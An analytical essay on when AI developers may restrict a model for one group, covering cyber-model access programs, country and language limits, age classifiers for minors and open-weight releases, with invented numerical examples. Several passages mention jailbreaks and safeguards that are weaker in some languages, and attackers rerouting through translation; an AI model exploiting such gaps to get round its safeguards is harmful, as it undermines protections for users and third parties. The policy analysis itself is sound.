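Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos to prevent misuse. In June 2026 it gave Mythos 5 to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and released the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5 to the public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing, the program that first offered Mythos, had just grown from about 50 organizations to about 200.

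Most users hardly notice the difference, since Fable 5's filters stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Biologists are affected more. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security, and biology blocks fell by only about 40% from the previous version, compared with 60% for cybersecurity. It is much harder to tell how many attacks the arrangement has prevented. More than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak that led to the model's suspension.

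Limits by country and ownership mostly come from law and national security. The export controls behind that suspension applied to foreign nationals, although the jailbreak would also have worked for Americans. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it would stop serving companies more than half owned by firms based in countries it doesn't support, such as China, citing legal, regulatory and security risks. Regional legal requirements can also delay a safeguard, as when OpenAI planned to introduce age prediction in the EU some weeks later than elsewhere.

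Of the limits that apply to one population, those based on language are most closely tied to weaker protection. Meta's 2024 model card for Llama 3.1 lists eight supported languages and strongly discourages developers from using the model in others without further training and controls. Meta explained that the model might produce text in other languages that doesn't meet its thresholds for safety and helpfulness.

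Meta's list of supported languages is at best a rough guide to safety. In Gaikwad's small test, the 8B version gave as many unsafe answers in Hindi, which Meta supports, as in Yoruba, which it doesn't. Unsupported languages are also rarely blocked. The model still answers in Yoruba, so labeling the language unsupported shifts responsibility to developers who use the model but doesn't by itself protect anyone.

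### Seven criteria

A developer considering a limit because one group is badly protected could require all of the following:

1. Tests reliably show that the safeguards fail more often for the group, or that the same answers harm its members more.
2. The harm falls on people in the group.
3. The restriction reduces that harm.
4. The group loses less from the restriction than it gains in safety, given the tools its members would use instead.
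5. No milder measure is sufficient.
6. The developer can accurately identify who belongs to the group.
7. The limit has a review date, and the people it affects have a say.

The demand for reliable measurement may be too strict in an emergency. It would have stopped Character.AI from acting in 2025, when Anand admitted that the effects of long chats were unknown. Families had already linked the app to deaths, and it would have been hard to tell them that the company needed another year of data. A developer could reasonably impose a provisional limit when the possible harm is severe and irreversible. But the limit should expire within a few months unless new evidence supports it. Otherwise, any worry about a group would be enough to exclude it indefinitely.

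Allowing limits only when the harm falls on the restricted group rules out some limits that many people would accept. The limit on Mythos fails this test, because a cyberattack hurts people other than the users who lack access. Limits that protect third parties need a separate justification, and a strong one when they cover a whole nationality. Suppose one user in 100,000 from an excluded country would misuse a model, compared with one in 200,000 elsewhere (invented rates). The excluded country's rate is twice as high, but the developer shuts out 99,999 harmless people for each attacker it stops, and that attacker may still get in through an account abroad. Vetting applicants is easier to defend because the decision depends on what each organization wants to do.

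The criteria can also conflict. A complete ban may reduce harm more than a warning does, but it takes more away from the group and makes every mistake in identifying members more serious. A developer therefore has to apply the criteria to a specific restriction. "Limiting the model for minors" could mean anything from a break reminder to a closed account, and whether the limit is justified may depend on which one is meant.

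### Would an age limit pass?

The evidence that minors differ from adults is stronger for their vulnerability to harm than for the model's robustness when they use it. Tests with minors have found many harmful answers but have rarely included adult accounts for comparison. Much of the harm falls on the young people themselves, as with advice on self-harm or extreme dieting. Helping a teenager plan a school shooting endangers other people, so refusing that help to 17-year-olds but not to 19-year-olds would make little sense.

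It is much less clear whether an age limit reduces harm. The closest evidence concerns social media in Australia, where platforms have had to keep under-16s from holding accounts since December 10, 2025. Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban* reports figures from the country's online safety regulator. In the first three months, the share of under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share using social media at all fell by only about a twentieth, from 85.9% to 81.5%.

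Researchers at the University of Newcastle followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 and found insufficient evidence that Australia's restriction on young people's social media accounts had any substantial early effect. Parents became less aware of what their children did on social media, and daily use of messaging apps rose. If a chatbot ban worked the same way, about 95% of young users would keep using the chatbot, many of them with less supervision. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot company can change the answers it gives to an account, while the Australian rule only governs who may hold one.

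Excluding a group also deprives its members of uses they value. Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?* analyzed 2,236 posts that 13- to 17-year-olds had made in Character.AI's official online community before the ban. The posters used characters for comfort, to practice writing and to build imaginary worlds. 59% had created their own characters, and one had written a three-book saga. These were enthusiasts, so the average teenager probably lost less. In a survey cited in the same article, 57% of US teenagers used AI to find information and 12% used it for emotional support or advice.

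The loss may be greatest for those who depended on the app most. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports a University of California, Berkeley bioethics professor's warning that young people who detach from an AI companion too quickly may be at risk of self-harm or suicide. Character.AI's shrinking daily allowance partly addressed this risk, but the whole transition took less than four weeks.

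Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues for milder measures: transparency, safeguards against documented harms and better tools for parents. Nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety were under consideration by August 2026, and Ambrose objects that many copy age verification and blanket bans from social media policy. The argument is persuasive only if the milder measures work, and Character.AI had already tried parental controls and stricter filters before it imposed a ban.

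OpenAI's alerts to parents show that a milder measure can fall short. Common Sense Media's testers created more than a dozen teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR it had serious concerns about the method because a link between accounts takes several hours to become active. The delay may explain part of the result, but some accounts had been linked for longer than the three hours OpenAI specified.

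Better alerts seem possible. In the same organization's tests of mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A developer that hasn't tried something comparable can't yet claim that only a ban would work.

### Identifying minors

A chatbot company usually has to guess who is a minor. Suppose 10% of users are minors, and a classifier flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults (invented figures). Out of every 1,000 users, it would flag 90 minors and 45 adults, and miss 10 minors.

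| | Restricted | Not restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minors | 90 | 10 |
| 900 adults | 45 | 855 |

A tenth of the minors escape the restriction, and 45 of the 135 restricted users, or a third, are adults. A 5% error rate sounds low, but adults outnumber minors nine to one. With $m$ as the share of users who are minors, $t$ as the share of minors flagged and $f$ as the share of adults flagged,

$$\text{share of restricted users who are minors} = \frac{m\,t}{m\,t + (1-m)\,f}$$

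A classifier that is good enough for one product can be useless for another. On a product for accountants where only 1% of users were minors, the same classifier would restrict nine minors and about 50 adults per 1,000 users, so 85% of those restricted would be adults.

Whether a third is too many depends on the restriction. If it benefits each minor by $B$ and harms each adult by $C$, the total benefit exceeds the total harm when $90B > 45C$, or when $B$ is more than half of $C$. This condition is easy to meet if the adult only has to take a selfie to regain full access, and much harder to meet if the company closes the account.

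The average can make a stricter setting look better than it is. Suppose the company could flag 97% of minors by also flagging 15% of adults. Per 1,000 users, it would restrict seven more minors and 90 more adults, or about 13 adults for each additional minor. This tightening might do net harm even if the restriction as a whole were still beneficial.

The invented figures are close to the real ones. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults when ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18. That would leave about 12 million minors without the teen settings.

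A good overall detection rate may hide failures among the users who most need to be found. If 85 of every 100 minors gave their real age and the system caught three of the other 15, it would miss 12% of minors overall but 80% of those who lied. Common Sense Media's testers tried a similar case by registering accounts as 19-year-olds and then posing as younger teenagers for a week. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reports that the test used 982 prompts. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13 but never switched an account to the teen settings.

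A week may be too short for a system that looks at usage over time, and adult testers may not behave like real teenagers. Still, a system that ignores a plain statement of age leaves an easy way around the limit, and many children would find it. In a survey of 1,270 UK children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, reported by Fortune (2026), 32% of the children admitted to bypassing an age check within two months. The most common method was a fake birthday (13%), followed by someone else's login (9%). Checking identity documents at sign-up would stop fake birthdays but not borrowed logins.

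Adults wrongly placed in the teen settings give up some privacy to correct the mistake. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that they can send a selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many adults object less to the extra step than to having to share more personal details because a chatbot got their age wrong.

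The classifier also creates records about people it labels correctly. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* reports that Character.AI collected chats, health-related disclosures and inferred ages, and used this data partly to check ages. After filing for bankruptcy in October 2026, the company planned to auction its platform along with users' chat histories and the risk scores of flagged users. Forty-two attorneys general urged the court to reject the sale. A developer that wants to identify vulnerable users should therefore decide in advance how soon it will delete these records.

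Stricter defaults for suspected minors come closer to meeting the seven criteria than a ban does, because mistakes have milder consequences and teenagers keep the useful parts of the product. There is no good evidence that either reduces harm. The Australian regulator is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, and a chatbot company could commit to a similar study when it introduces a limit. It could also ask teenagers what they would lose, which researchers studying Character.AI learned by reading what teenagers had written.

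### Excluding a language or its speakers

Suppose a model's safeguards are weak in Lao, and the developer has confirmed the difference with several hundred jailbreak attempts and had Lao speakers check the labels. The developer could use location or account settings to exclude people who speak Lao, or it could block requests written in Lao, which would affect a different group of people.

If the danger is an attack on third parties, excluding a language's speakers achieves little, because outsiders can still write in that language with translation software. In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 attacks in Lao, 200 from Lao speakers and 800 from outsiders, and 30% of each group's attacks succeed. Excluding every Lao speaker would prevent 60 of the 300 successful attacks. Blocking Lao would stop all 300, but the attackers could try again in English. If they retried all 1,000 attacks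 and 2% succeeded, there would be 20 successful attacks, 280 fewer than without the block.

Nearly all the people who lose the service are harmless. If Lao speakers also send 100,000 harmless requests in the same period, the developer blocks about 357 of them for each attack it prevents. Bilingual speakers can switch to English, but those who speak only Lao lose the model entirely. The limit reduces harm, but mainly to other people, so it fails the test that the prevented harm would otherwise have fallen on the group.

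A narrower block could stop the same attacks while blocking far fewer harmless requests. Suppose all the attacks concern cybersecurity or weapons, and only 1% of the harmless requests do. Blocking those subjects in Lao would block 1,000 harmless requests, or fewer than four for each attack prevented. This requires a filter that recognizes the subject of a Lao request, which is probably easier than judging whether the request is harmful. The developer could also have a less capable model answer in Lao, much as Anthropic has older models answer requests that Fable blocks. That would limit the damage from a successful attack even if the less capable model were no harder to jailbreak.

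When the answers endanger Lao speakers themselves, for example by encouraging self-harm, the limit at least protects the people it restricts. Blocking the language is still better than excluding its speakers, because bilingual people can then use the model in English, where the safeguards work. For people who speak only Lao, the result depends on what they would use instead. If they would turn to an open model with weaker safeguards, the block could make them less safe. A developer could keep the model available in Lao for most subjects and answer questions about self-harm with a fixed text written by Lao-speaking clinicians.

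Identifying a language is usually easier than identifying a minor, because the evidence is in the request. Short messages, mixed languages, closely related dialects and unusual spelling make it harder, and attackers can exploit all of these. Identifying a language's speakers is much less reliable. A location in Laos is weak evidence that someone writes in Lao, and a list of users in Laos would miss a Lao speaker in Paris.

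The limit should end on a fixed date unless new tests justify keeping it. Otherwise the developer may never finish the fix, particularly if few Lao speakers pay for the product. The end date makes the developer run the tests again, and the people who check the answers can also report which uses they have lost because of the limit.

### The discrimination objection

A limit of this kind treats people worse because of a group they belong to. The developer trained the model on less Lao text and tested it less in Lao, then withdrew it from Lao speakers, who did not cause the weak safeguards. Language is also closely tied to ethnicity and nationality, so a rule that mentions neither can still affect almost only one ethnic or national group. Once people lose access, the developer hears fewer complaints from them and has less reason to improve the model.

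Defenders of a limit can reply that giving everyone the same model doesn't treat them equally if it protects some of them less, as model X does for people in group C compared with group A in the invented example. This is a good reply when the excluded people are the ones in danger, but it fails when they lose a service so that a hospital elsewhere is safer. In that case the developer owes them something in return, such as priority for the fix or a less capable model in the meantime.

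Another defense of age limits is that everyone is young once. An age limit that stays the same for decades restricts every person for the same number of years, while a language limit may affect some people all their lives and others never. This makes an age limit less suspect, but it doesn't justify any particular age. Common Sense Media detected no meaningful difference between how ChatGPT treated accounts registered to 13-year-olds and those registered to 17-year-olds. A limit that suits 13-year-olds may be needlessly strict for 17-year-olds.

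Adults can also object that the developer should not protect them from themselves. When the risk is to the user, giving adult Lao speakers a clear warning that the safeguards are weaker in Lao and letting them choose respects them more than a block does. But a warning is a poor substitute for a block when the user is in a crisis, and it does not protect third parties. The case for letting adults decline a limit is therefore strongest when the limit protects only them.

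Judging applicants one at a time may not fully avoid the objection. Mythos is open in principle to anyone with a suitable purpose, but Anthropic invites organizations to apply, so an independent researcher may have no route in. Companies can also get access by paying for Claude Enterprise, which lets them use Mythos through a security product without passing the cybersecurity vetting. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that giving a capability to only 200 organizations barely helps the industry as a whole. A developer that vets applicants should check whether its approval rates differ by country and organization size.

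Classifiers need the same check, because their mistakes may fall mostly on one kind of adult. In the example above, suppose 100 of the 900 adults are teachers and parents who often ask about schoolwork. If the classifier wrongly flags 25 of them and 20 of the other 800 adults, the overall error rate is still 5%, but the rate is 25% for the teachers and parents and 2.5% for everyone else. A developer that reports only the overall rate would hide how a safeguard meant for one group affects another.

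### Models with released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run copies without an account, age check or language filter. A company that hosts the model can add limits to its own service, but users can switch to another host or run the model themselves. License terms deter only people who expect enforcement.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't exclude one population from using them. Meta supports eight languages for Llama 3.1, and Bengali is not among them, but anyone can run the 8B version in Bengali, where Atil and colleagues found its safeguards weak. A review date would not help, because the developer can't recall the copies. It can release a better version, but people who prefer the weaker safeguards will keep the old one. The developer therefore has to decide before publishing the weights whether the model is acceptable for every group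 without any outside filter. If it is not, the developer can fix the model first or keep the weights private.
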